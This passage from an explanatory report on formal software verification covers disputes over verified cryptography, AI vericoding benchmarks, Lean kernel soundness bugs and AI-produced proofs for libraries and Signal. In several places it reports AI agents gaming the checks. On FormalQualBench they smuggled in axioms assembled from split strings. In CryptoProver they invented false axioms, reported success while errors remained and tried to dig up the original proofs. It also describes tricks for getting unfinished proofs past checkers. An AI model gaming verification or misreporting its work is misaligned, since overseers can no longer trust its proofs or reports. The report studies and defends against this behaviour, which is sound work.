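The same kinds of failure have come up again in libraries in use today. Cryspen's Rust cryptography library, libcrux, includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two recent standards meant to resist quantum computers. In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software published a first set of flaws in Cryspen's libraries. The firm complained in *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* that Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance".

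Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), acknowledging two recent bugs in libcrux. One was in fallback code that he had written for certain processors and that his test machines never ran. The other was in an unproved wrapper around an older library. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," he wrote. He added that libcrux was still in pre-release, that parts of it had no proof yet, and that Cryspen was revising its documentation to make the guarantees clearer.

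In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unproved code. One of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and another let a counter overflow, so the library reused a number that must never repeat, as in the KRACK attack. He places the other four in the verified part. Three affect ML-KEM: a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about converting data to bytes. The fourth, a wrong specification of multiplication for ML-DSA, undermines the proofs for a version tuned to Intel processors.

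Bhargavan's statement and Kobeissi's four findings can be reconciled. The findings are errors in specifications and proofs, and a program can work correctly even if its specification is wrong. But the proof then gives users no reason to believe that the program works, so they have to rely on tests, as they would with unverified software. In nine years of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use, Bhargavan and his colleagues twice had to correct the specification. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved C that accompany some 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

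Kobeissi has also criticised hax, which translates Cryspen's Rust code into F*, the language Cryspen uses for its proofs. If the translation changes the meaning of a program, the proof does not cover the original Rust code. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi describes three classes of mismatch between the Rust code and its translation. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) put the total at 16 vulnerabilities in six projects.

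Both sides have a commercial interest, as Cryspen sells verified software and Symbolic Software sells reviews of cryptographic software. The handling of the reports worsened the dispute. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), Cryspen blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories."

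Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but judged that Amazon managed them better because it documents what each proof covers and reruns the proofs whenever the code changes. Users can check whether a verified library's developers do both before relying on it.

A smaller case from the same spring involves lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote in Lean. Its main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The researcher Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent test the library with many malformed files. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two flaws outside that code. The code that reads archive files had no proof, and it used the size given in the file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program request an enormous amount of memory and crash. The other flaw was a buffer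 overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

Neither flaw contradicts the theorem, which covers only files that the library has compressed, and an attacker has no reason to send one of those. A more useful theorem for a program that opens files from strangers would be that no input can make it crash or use more than a set amount of memory, though even that theorem would have depended on the runtime.

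### Attacks without a software flaw

Some attackers don't need a bug. In a phishing attack, an attacker tricks an employee into typing a password into a fake website, then uses it to log in. A login page's specification requires it to admit anyone who supplies the right password, so even a perfectly verified page lets the attacker in. It also admits attackers who use passwords stolen from another company and employees who abuse their legitimate access. An attacker can also send so many valid requests that a server can't serve anyone else.

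The helicopter's designers assumed that nobody could guess the encryption key, and they did not address radio jamming or attempts to overwhelm the link to the ground station. Someone who stole the key from the ground station could have sent commands that the proved system would have accepted as genuine and passed to the flight computer.

Developers can respond by changing what they specify. If a login also requires a physical security key that works only with the genuine website, a phished password is not enough to get in. A payment system can require a second person's approval for large sums. A proof can show that the software always enforces such a rule, but people have to choose the rule. Isolation also limits the damage from a stolen account, since a thief who logs in as the camera operator can reach only the camera.

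## How does an AI system write a program together with its proof?

In vericoding, an AI model generates code together with a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. For the copy routine, a person would write the lines that begin with "requires" and "ensures", and the model would write the loop and its invariants.

### The loop, step by step

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used a simple version of the process:

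1. A script gives the model a file with the specification and marked gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills the gaps. It may add helper functions, loop invariants and lemmas (smaller theorems that the main proof uses).
3. The script searches the model's text for known tricks that bypass the proof.
4. The proof tool checks the completed file.
5. If the file passes both checks, the task is solved. Otherwise the script sends the error messages to the model, which tries again, up to five times for most tasks.

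The model can change its code as well as its proof between attempts, so it can switch to an implementation that is easier to prove correct.

One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of bits with the lowest bit first. The specification defines the value of a list, val, as its first bit plus twice the value of the rest, and requires that val(add(a, b)) = val(a) + val(b). A model might use the method taught at school, with a carry c, counting missing bits as 0:

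```
addc(a, b, c):
    if a and b are both empty, return [c]
    s := first bit of a + first bit of b + c
    return (s mod 2) followed by addc(rest of a, rest of b, s div 2)

add(a, b) := addc(a, b, 0)
```

The obvious proof is by induction, which means assuming the claim for shorter lists and deriving it for longer ones. But if both first bits are 1, the next call has a carry of 1, and the assumption covers only calls with a carry of 0. The checker rejects this proof. A proof assistant also displays the goal that remains unproved, and the 1 in that goal is a strong hint that the model needs a more general lemma:

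```
val(addc(a, b, c)) = val(a) + val(b) + c      for c = 0 or 1
```

Now the induction works. Let x and y be the first bits, a′ and b′ the rest of the lists, and s = x + y + c. Since s is at most 3, the next carry is again 0 or 1, so the assumption applies to the next call:

```
val(addc(a, b, c)) = (s mod 2) + 2·(val(a′) + val(b′) + s div 2)
                   = s + 2·val(a′) + 2·val(b′)
                   = val(a) + val(b) + c
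```

Setting c to 0 gives the specification.

Newer systems use an agent, which is a model that can run tools and edit files over many steps. The agent can search a library for useful theorems, or turn each unproved step into a separate lemma and work on the lemmas one at a time.

### Why a model's mistakes do not get through

A checker is sound if it accepts only proofs whose conclusions follow from its axioms. It applies the same rules to every step, whoever wrote it, and ignores the model's explanations. If a model misuses a lemma or cites one that doesn't exist, the checker returns an error, so the mistake wastes computing time but cannot produce a false theorem.

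A developer can therefore let an unreliable model try a thousand times and keep the one attempt that passes. Doing the same with tests would be risky, because a few of a thousand wrong programs may pass by luck.

The checker gives no such protection against a wrong definition. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer describes using Claude Code in 2025 to formalise his old paper about concurrent programs. The agent often corrected its own errors by building the project and reading the error messages. On rare occasions it misunderstood a concept in a way that caused no error, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on them. Finding and undoing these mistakes took so long that he thought he would have finished sooner by hand. Models have improved a lot since then, but a kernel still cannot check whether a definition captures the intended concept.

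Developers also use checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When people or other models do the scoring, a model can learn to produce answers that merely look good. With proofs, the score can be whether the checker accepts the attempt.

Xin, Schneidman and colleagues report in *AXLE* (2026) that one training step typically samples thousands of candidate proofs, so the checker has to be fast as well as strict. They warn that a checker that accepts unfinished proofs or altered theorems would train the model to produce them.

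### How often models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 7,141 for Lean. The specifications came from programming exercises, older verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and the weakest 13% were excluded from the tests. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. On an easier task, in which the model only has to get an existing Dafny program through the verifier, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

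The three percentages are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ. Well over half of the Lean tasks come from a collection with no Dafny or Verus version, and some of those require several functions that work together. Zhao, Yang and colleagues removed this difference in *AlgoVeri* by specifying the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Gemini-3 Flash, a Google model, solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The order is the same and the gap between Dafny and Lean is wider in relative terms, so the mix of tasks can't be the main reason for the gap.

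How much work the model must do depends on the language. Dafny has a solver, so the model can concentrate on the algorithm and its invariants. Verus also has a solver, but the model must follow Rust's strict memory rules. In Lean, the model must write the proof itself. Zhao and colleagues found that models writing Verus or Lean often made errors of syntax and meaning that further attempts did not fix. Repeated attempts tripled Gemini-3's success rate in Dafny, while GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, soon stopped improving.

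Results from agents suggest that Lean's disadvantage has shrunk, at least for short programs. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks that is also part of the vericoding benchmark. Each task starts with a description in ordinary language. The agent writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written one. It also writes a program and proves that the program meets the human-written specification. In CLEVER's original evaluation, no system completed all these steps for more than one task, and the best system proved 14 programs correct.

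Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. The table therefore also gives results for the 78 tasks that had a sound specification and no other defect. In the last row, each agent proved its program against a specification it had written itself, and the proof counts only if that specification was a defensible reading of the description.

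| Programs proved correct | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human specification, all 161 tasks | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| Human specification, 78 sound tasks | 90% | 92% | 68% |
| Agent's own specification, 157 feasible tasks | 96% | 90% | 75% |

The last row is the least certain because the agents themselves judged which readings were defensible, although the researchers inspected Claude's judgements. The original evaluation used older models, different tools and a limit of ten minutes per task, so better models account for only part of the improvement. The tasks are small, mostly single functions like those in programming exercises. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table and would probably do better.

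Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, gave an agent the larger task of writing an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor family. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, finished within 30 minutes without human help. It wrote 1,859 lines of verified Rocq, which a tool then translated into C++. The program passed 265 tests that a model had written and did not crash on any of 98 million automatically generated inputs.

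When Fang and Xiong gave the agent the same 30 minutes with Dafny, it did not finish the verification. They attribute the difference to feedback, because Rocq shows exactly which goal remains after a failed step, as in the binary addition example, while Dafny's solver often just ran out of time. One run with each tool is very little evidence, but it makes sense that the solver helps most when the model has only a few attempts, and detailed errors help most when an agent can keep working on them.

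The agent also wrote the interpreter's specifications. For an instruction that jumps to a computed address, one theorem states that the lowest bit of the new address is always 0. An interpreter that always jumped to address 0 would also satisfy this theorem, but other theorems specify the correct address and require that the instruction leave memory and all other registers unchanged. Anyone who wants to rely on the interpreter therefore has to read all the theorems and decide whether together they cover everything that matters.

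### Files that pass but prove the wrong thing

The easiest way to get an unfinished proof past Lean's compiler is to write the placeholder `sorry` where the proof is missing. Lean then compiles the file with only a warning, so programmers can work on the rest of it. In Dafny and Verus, `assume(false)` has a similar effect because it makes the verifier assume a contradiction, from which anything can be proved.

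A file can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Searching the text for the word "axiom" can miss this. On FormalQualBench, a benchmark from the company Math Inc, the coding agents Codex and OpenCode submitted solutions that compiled without the required proof. Xin and colleagues describe one that assembled the word from "ax" and "iom" while Lean was processing the file, then used the resulting axiom to prove the theorem.

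A third trick is to change the meaning of the theorem while keeping its wording. Xin and colleagues give the example of a file that defines its own `sqrt` function, which returns its input, and then proves that sqrt 4 = 4. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but a reader would assume that `sqrt` meant the square root.

Their tool, `verify_proof`, guards against all of these. It takes the candidate file and a separate file containing the intended theorem. It rejects placeholders, axioms other than three standard ones, theorems that do not match the separate file, and definitions marked as unsafe, which can bypass the kernel.

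`verify_proof` assumes that everything in Lean's memory from the file passed through the kernel. Lean files can contain metaprograms, programs that run while Lean processes the file, and a hostile one can insert a "theorem" without any check. Two stricter tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, catch this by running every declaration through the kernel again. On 1,000 requests from users of the AXLE service, the median check took 1 second with `verify_proof`, 10 seconds with SafeVerify and 96 seconds with Comparator. `verify_proof` and Comparator gave the same verdict in all 938 cases that Comparator finished in time. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that `verify_proof` accepted, but only because it mishandled the names of some helper functions. Xin and colleagues were comparing their own tool with its rivals, on requests from users who mostly had no reason to cheat, so the agreement is weak evidence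 about how the tools handle deliberate attacks.

All three tools check a proof against a given theorem, so none can help if the theorem is wrong. In the extreme case, the precondition is impossible to meet. If the copy routine required both n ≤ m and n > m, no call could satisfy the precondition, and a verifier would accept any code for the routine. A programmer would notice the mistake as soon as other verified code tried to call the routine, because the caller could not prove the precondition. Unverified code does not have to prove it, so the mistake can go unnoticed if only unverified code calls the routine.

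Weak or impossible requirements often come from small slips. The most common slip in CLEVER's specifications, found in 15 tasks, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For the copy routine, the correct requirement is that for every k, *if* k < n then dst[k] = src[k]. With "and", the specification requires every number k to be less than n, which no program can achieve.

An agent that fails to prove a correct program against an impossible specification will often work out why, but a specification that is too weak doesn't make the proof fail. In the CLEVER study, attempting the proofs exposed only about half of the wrong specifications. For most of the others, the agents proved a program correct against the wrong specification. Claude did this 34 times.

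Comparing two specifications exposed more of the errors, but this check can also fail. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. Any two specifications that no program can satisfy are therefore equivalent, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues recommend also requiring an example program that provably meets each specification, which would exclude such specifications.

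Tests can also help catch programs that exploit a weak specification. Bursuc and colleagues hid the tests for some tasks from the model and ran them on the finished program. Earlier researchers had used automatically generated tests to look for faults in CLEVER's specifications and flagged 18 of them, far fewer than the 80 that the agents found. The agents' judgements were fairly consistent. GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them blamed the benchmark's own definitions in 77 of the 81 tasks where Claude had found them at fault. It seems sensible to have several models criticise a specification before anyone relies on it, though models can share a misunderstanding, and a person still has to decide what the program is for.

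### False proofs that a kernel accepted

Everything so far assumes that the kernel is sound. In the summer of 2026, people using AI models showed several times that Lean's kernel was unsound. They looked for a proof of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof. Any statement follows from `False`, so someone who can prove `False` can also "prove" that an insecure program is secure.

According to Lean's (2026) release notes of 22 July, Patrick Hulin found one such flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The flaw did not affect Comparator.

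A more serious flaw emerged days later. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers. The disproof contained no placeholder. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in the spring, reduced it to a short proof of `False` on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after he reported it. The kernel had failed to check certain arguments in definitions of nested data types. A proof exploiting this flaw could also pass Comparator, which relies on the same kernel.

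Lean's developers then reviewed the kernel more widely. The release notes of 10 August 2026 list several more repairs, including a fix for another flaw that affected Comparator. The notes of 14 September describe three more ways to prove `False`, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models and reported.

One of the three involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test sometimes misses an equality, so it can confirm that A equals B and B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel stored its results in groups, so once it had confirmed the first two equalities, it accepted the third. Its answer therefore depended on which comparisons it had already made. A carefully built file used this inconsistency to define an object whose type and computation rule disagreed, and derived `False` from it.

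Another flaw let programs extract data from some proofs. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so if a program could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another, someone could conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel must normally block such extraction, but it failed to recognise some statements as statements and skipped the check for them.

The last of the three was an ordinary memory error. Lean counts how many parts of a program still use an object and releases the object's memory when the count reaches zero. An attacker could write a file that made the 32-bit counter overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this caused a use-after-free error in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Most of the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159 were errors of the same kind.

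Errors outside the kernel can have a similar effect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The flaw behind this was in a function that extracts parts of strings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security firm found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Machine Logic's blog post about the Collatz case.

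### Why several checkers are better than one

A kernel is small enough for others to write their own version. Lean's developers run a public site for such kernels, and a June presentation from Lean (2026) names nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself, alongside the official C++ kernel. A false proof then goes undetected only if every kernel the user runs accepts it. If the kernels' results differ, at least one has a bug.

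This worked for some of the summer's flaws. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited the equality test, and the memory error did not affect it because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. But nanoda had the same gap as the official kernel in the check that keeps data out of proofs, so a user who ran only those two would have accepted the false proof that exploited it. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this gap.

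Kumar fooled two kernels at once in a different way. According to Lean's notes of 28 July 2026, nanoda did not share the flaw with nested data types, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated nanoda bug that its developers had only just fixed. Anyone using a slightly older version of nanoda would have seen both kernels accept the disproof of Collatz. Independent kernels therefore make a false proof harder to construct, but an attacker with a capable model can search each one for bugs, much as with a browser.

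An agent that proves its own developer's code is very unlikely to exploit a kernel bug by accident. All three of Selsam's flaws needed a deliberately constructed file. The danger is greater for anyone who accepts proofs from strangers, and perhaps for companies that train models by rewarding proofs a checker accepts, because training will reinforce any proof that passes, even one that exploits a bug.

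*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a bet on whether models trained against Lean will learn to exploit its soundness bugs. Max, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, bets that they will, because reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat. FormalQualBench offers some support for his view, since agents there used hidden axioms to get around the proof when a plain build allowed it. But Xin and colleagues found no invalid proof in ordinary use that passed their quick check and failed a stricter one. A company can use the quick check for training and still run each finished proof through Comparator and an up-to-date independent kernel before release, which usually takes a few minutes at most.

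## What has been proved about software already in use?

The developers of seL4 and CompCert designed their programs to be verified, but most of the software that attackers target was written without any plan to verify it. In the second half of 2026, several groups used AI agents to prove properties of this existing software. Their theorems vary widely in strength. Some show only that a program doesn't crash, others show that it computes the right result, and one set shows that an attacker on the network can't read a message.

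### Proving that a program does not crash

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library needs a small test program, called a harness, that passes the input to the library's functions. For an image library it might look like this:

```
harness(data, size):
    image := decode(data, size)
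    if decode succeeded:
        assert width(image) > 0
        release(image)
```

A fuzzer runs the harness on as many inputs as it has time for. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem that used Claude to prove security properties of 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries. Claude turned each harness into a specification, which for this example would be:

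```
for every data with size < 64 MB:
    harness(data, size) exits normally
```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 harnesses exit normally, meaning with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Rocq checked the proofs, which total 180 million lines according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

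Because the harnesses already existed, nobody had to write down what 123 libraries are supposed to do. The resulting specifications are weak. For example, a decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy the one above. As with OSS-Verify, the theorem also covers only the calls that the harness makes.

The work exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several:

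- In a decompression routine, a counter could fall below its smallest value and wrap round to a huge one, after which the program could write outside its buffer.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, and only with more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because those run faster, so they rarely reach such a case.
- A read went out of range only after a particular sequence of operations on open files.
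- The widely used XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let a caller get around a restriction on loading files.

Claude also repaired bugs and proved the repaired versions. The last bug on the list differs from the others because a program that loads a forbidden file may still run normally. A no-crash theorem would not exclude this error unless a harness happened to test for it, so Claude probably noticed it while reading the code. In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for such errors, and the simplest worked best.

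The theorems cover single-threaded, statically linked programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running on a mathematical model of Linux. Proof projects often choose RISC-V because its instruction set is small and openly documented. But most phones and servers have Arm or x86 processors, so the users of these libraries run different machine code. A mistake in the C source would usually appear in every version, so the RISC-V proof is good evidence about the source, but not about assembly routines written for x86 or errors in an x86 compiler. The theorems also don't cover browsers or servers that run many threads, where one thread can release memory that another is still using.

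The project has 15 named authors, who did more than run Claude, since someone has to be responsible for the models of the processor and Linux.

### Proving that cryptographic code computes the right result

A proof of functional correctness would rule out a decoder that always returns a black picture, but it requires a specification of the right picture. Cryptography is well suited to such proofs because published standards define the right output for every input.

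SymCrypt, the library that Ho and colleagues verified, is the main cryptographic provider for Windows and for Microsoft's Azure Linux. Their theorems show that 16,680 lines of Rust compute what the standards require and never stop with a runtime error. About 45% of those lines are experimental code that Microsoft does not ship with SymCrypt. The deployed part includes ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. People review the formal versions of the standards against the published text, and these are only about 2,400 lines, not counting the processor instructions. Agents wrote some 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof.

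One of the bugs they found was in SHAKE, a relative of SHA-3 that produces as many pseudo-random bytes as a program requests, in instalments. SymCrypt's routine first copied any bytes left over from an unfinished eight-byte block, then whole blocks, then the remainder. But it wrote the whole blocks at the start of the output instead of after the leftover bytes, so it overwrote those bytes and left a gap further on. The bug had no effect if each request began on a multiple of eight. ML-KEM makes repeated requests, so it could have received wrong bytes. The agent could not complete the proof for the unaligned case, and it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers also found the bug, by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

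Another bug was in an implementation of FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM. A constant-time function has to return 255 if two arrays are equal and 0 if they differ. It first merges all the differences between the arrays into one 16-bit number d, which is 0 only if the arrays are equal. Then it computes:

```
result = lowest 8 bits of ((d − 1) shifted right by 8 places)

d = 0:        −1 wraps round to 2^32 − 1, result 255   (correct)
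d = 65,535:   65,534 shifted by 8 places is 255        (should be 0)
```

The code should have shifted by 16 places, which gives 0 in the second case and still gives 255 in the first. FrodoKEM uses this comparison to detect manipulated messages. If the comparison wrongly reports equality, the program returns a value that depends on the secret it has just decrypted. Once the shift was corrected, Lean's automatic tactics proved the function correct without further help.

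The hardest part of a correctness proof can be showing that the program finishes. ML-KEM needs an array of 256 numbers below 3329. It takes three bytes from SHAKE, splits them into two 12-bit numbers, discards any that are too large, and repeats. In principle it could discard numbers forever, and then every theorem about ML-KEM would have to begin with "if the program finishes". An agent took less than an hour to turn a known argument against this into a 1,400-line Lean proof:

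1. SHAKE's inner function permutes a finite set of states, so applying it again and again must eventually lead back to the starting state.
2. The starting state contains 43 suitably placed groups of three zero bytes. Each group yields the number 0 twice, and 0 is below 3329.
3. Each return to the starting state therefore adds at least 86 numbers, so the third return fills the array.

The first return takes an astronomically long time. The theorem therefore shows that the loop ends, not that it ends soon.

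Ho and colleagues estimate that verification cost a few dollars of AI usage per line of Rust, though the cost varied widely by algorithm and model. Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of the proofs. Of three later models compared on seven hard proofs, only Opus 5 completed each proof in a single session, and it was 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and 2.5 times cheaper. Early in the project, one layer of ML-KEM took about six months. By the end, adding a whole algorithm took about a week of an agent's work and a few days of human review. The tools had also improved, so better models don't explain the whole difference. The agents still tried to cheat by using unsound assumptions or weakening the goals, so people had to read every main theorem.

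### A proof in 11 hours, after a false one

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) set out to block this kind of cheating automatically. Their system, CryptoProver, runs a coding agent with the verifier Verus. They tested it mainly on curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve arithmetic library that Signal uses. Three people had already verified this library in five months, which provided a human proof for comparison.

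An early version of CryptoProver received the library with all its proofs removed and reported restoring 97.1% of them. An audit found that 11 of these proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, and 10 of the axioms were false. One amounted to claiming that any bytes are the correct compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs passed when checked alone but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

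The prompt had forbidden adding axioms or breaking proofs in other modules. The agent obeyed only the rule that a program enforced, which forbade changing the specification it was proving. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced the instructions with eight automatic checks. They also started a new session for each module, because every invented axiom they traced came from a long session. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

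In the main experiment, people supplied the contracts (the preconditions and postconditions of the functions that other programs call) and a library of trusted facts, including 48 axioms. The agent had to write all the intermediate specifications and proofs without changing the program.

| Set-up | Hours | AI cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 with CryptoProver | 11.4 | $467 | Whole library verified |
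| Claude Opus 4.8 with CryptoProver | 62.3 | $857 | Whole library verified |
| Claude Fable 5 without CryptoProver | 7.4 | $1,117 | Agent reported success with seven errors left |

When run without CryptoProver, the agent also tried 38 times to search the project's history, which might have contained the original proof, but the experimenters had cut off its network access.

People had split the library into tasks, put them in order and developed the automatic checks using this same library, so it would be wrong to conclude that 11 hours of computing replaced five months of work. Each row of the table comes from a single run. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that one of the researchers, Clark Barrett, is also co-chief executive of &Truth, a startup that hopes to verify software with AI.

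CryptoProver needed much less preparation and time for chacha20, a small encryption library that nobody had verified before. People wrote the formal version of the standard, and the agent finished the proof in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, and the library's faster versions for processors with vector instructions remain unproved.

Like the SymCrypt proofs, CryptoProver's do not cover timing leaks.

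### Proving that Signal keeps messages secret

An app can leak messages even if all its encryption functions are correct. In the KRACK attack, the cipher worked as specified, but the phone installed the same key twice. A messaging app therefore also needs a sound protocol, which determines which keys it uses and when it replaces and deletes them. Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages all use the Signal protocol.

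In November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had proved security properties of libsignal, the library containing Signal's own implementation of its protocol. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the theorems cover confidentiality, authentication (knowing who is at the other end) and the protection of both earlier and later messages if someone steals keys.

In simplified form, each phone holds a secret k that it keeps replacing:

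```
key for message i  =  F(k_i)
k_(i+1)            =  G(k_i)      then the phone deletes k_i
k_new              =  H(k, s)     after the phones agree on a fresh secret s
```

An attacker who copies k_5 from a phone cannot work out k_4 or decrypt earlier messages recorded from the network, because G is practically impossible to reverse. This is called forward secrecy. It doesn't protect old messages still stored on the phone.

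The attacker can compute k_6 and k_7, however, and read the next messages. This ends when the phones agree on a fresh secret s and mix it in, because k_new depends on a value that the attacker doesn't know. This recovery is called post-compromise security. It only works if the attacker has lost access to the phone, since an attacker who still has access can copy each new secret.

Signal's current scheme, the Triple Ratchet, combines fresh secrets from conventional cryptography with others designed to resist quantum computers. Another part of the protocol, PQXDH, sets up the first shared secret, even when the recipient is offline. PQXDH keeps messages secret from a future quantum computer, but its authentication still relies on an assumption from conventional cryptography.

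DeepMind's proof starts from the library as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux, so, like the later seL4 proof, it does not require trust in the compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million cover the behaviour of the machine instructions. The theorem applies to only one compiled version, so a new release of the library needs at least a repaired proof.

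Users still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine. That is roughly ten times as long as the formal standards in the SymCrypt project, which describes far less of the hardware. Agents wrote the first version of the machine description. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every security specification and that agents flagged 1% of the codebase for closer human review.

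The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptography works. Part of this assumption is mathematical, for example that nobody can efficiently solve certain problems on elliptic curves, and no proof about software can remove it. The other part is that the code computes the right results, which CryptoProver proved for curve25519-dalek. Combining the two proofs would require showing that both rely on the same contracts and that the compiled library matches the Rust source. The assumption is a real gap in the guarantee, because Signal also uses libcrux, according to Ho and colleagues, and a flaw in that library had already caused decryption failures in Signal.

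To test their specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is much stronger evidence than a failed proof, which might only mean that the agent stopped searching. IronFleet's incomplete specification had failed a similar test. Still, two known bugs are a small test for a specification of this size, and repeating the test with hundreds of deliberate changes would be useful.

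UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified, that Signal's earlier verification work helped them, and that DeepMind did not disclose the cost. The project took four weeks of calendar time for a team with many agents, so it can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years. The theorem does not cover the rest of the Signal app or the phone's operating system.

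### Was it the first proof of its kind?

ETV Bharat quotes DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri as claiming that AI had never before verified a widely deployed cryptographic protocol "at this depth", and that nobody had verified the implementation of such a protocol "by any method, with or without AI".

Parts of Signal's code already had proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about SPQR, the component that supplies the quantum-resistant secrets in the Triple Ratchet. The proofs run automatically whenever Signal's engineers change the code, and they fail if a change could, for example, make the program stop with a runtime error. Cryspen wrote that they covered only the core of SPQR and that verifying all of Signal was "still some distance away". These proofs are much narrower than DeepMind's, but Signal's engineers can maintain them as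 part of their normal work.

Signal Shot has the same target as AlphaProof Code. It is a joint project of Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) reports that the project was announced at a workshop in Paris as a challenge to the community to verify both the protocol and the app. Lean's creator, de Moura, says the plan is to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean with Aeneas, the tool from the SymCrypt project, and then prove it correct. Slides by Tegmark (2026), who represents the foundation, show work on individual functions of curve25519-dalek, such as one that must return its input modulo a prime.

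Signal Shot therefore starts from the source code, including low-level arithmetic that DeepMind assumed to be correct. Its users would have to trust the Rust compiler and the translation. However, a proof about source code can apply to phones with different processors and is easier to update after a change. DeepMind was the first to publish a proof that connects the protocol's security to its compiled code, so neither Signal Shot nor Cryspen's work contradicts its claims.

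Other protocols make the broader claim harder to defend than the claim about AI and depth. *From Specs to Apps* (2026), which verifies models of Signal and WhatsApp, cites an earlier tool called CryptoBap that analyses the compiled code of cryptographic protocols. In 2023 its developers used it to verify secrecy and authentication properties of WireGuard, a widely deployed protocol for private networks. DeepMind's statement can be true only if "a protocol like this" means a messaging protocol, or if "verified" means a proof as detailed as DeepMind's.

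### Which errors each kind of proof excludes

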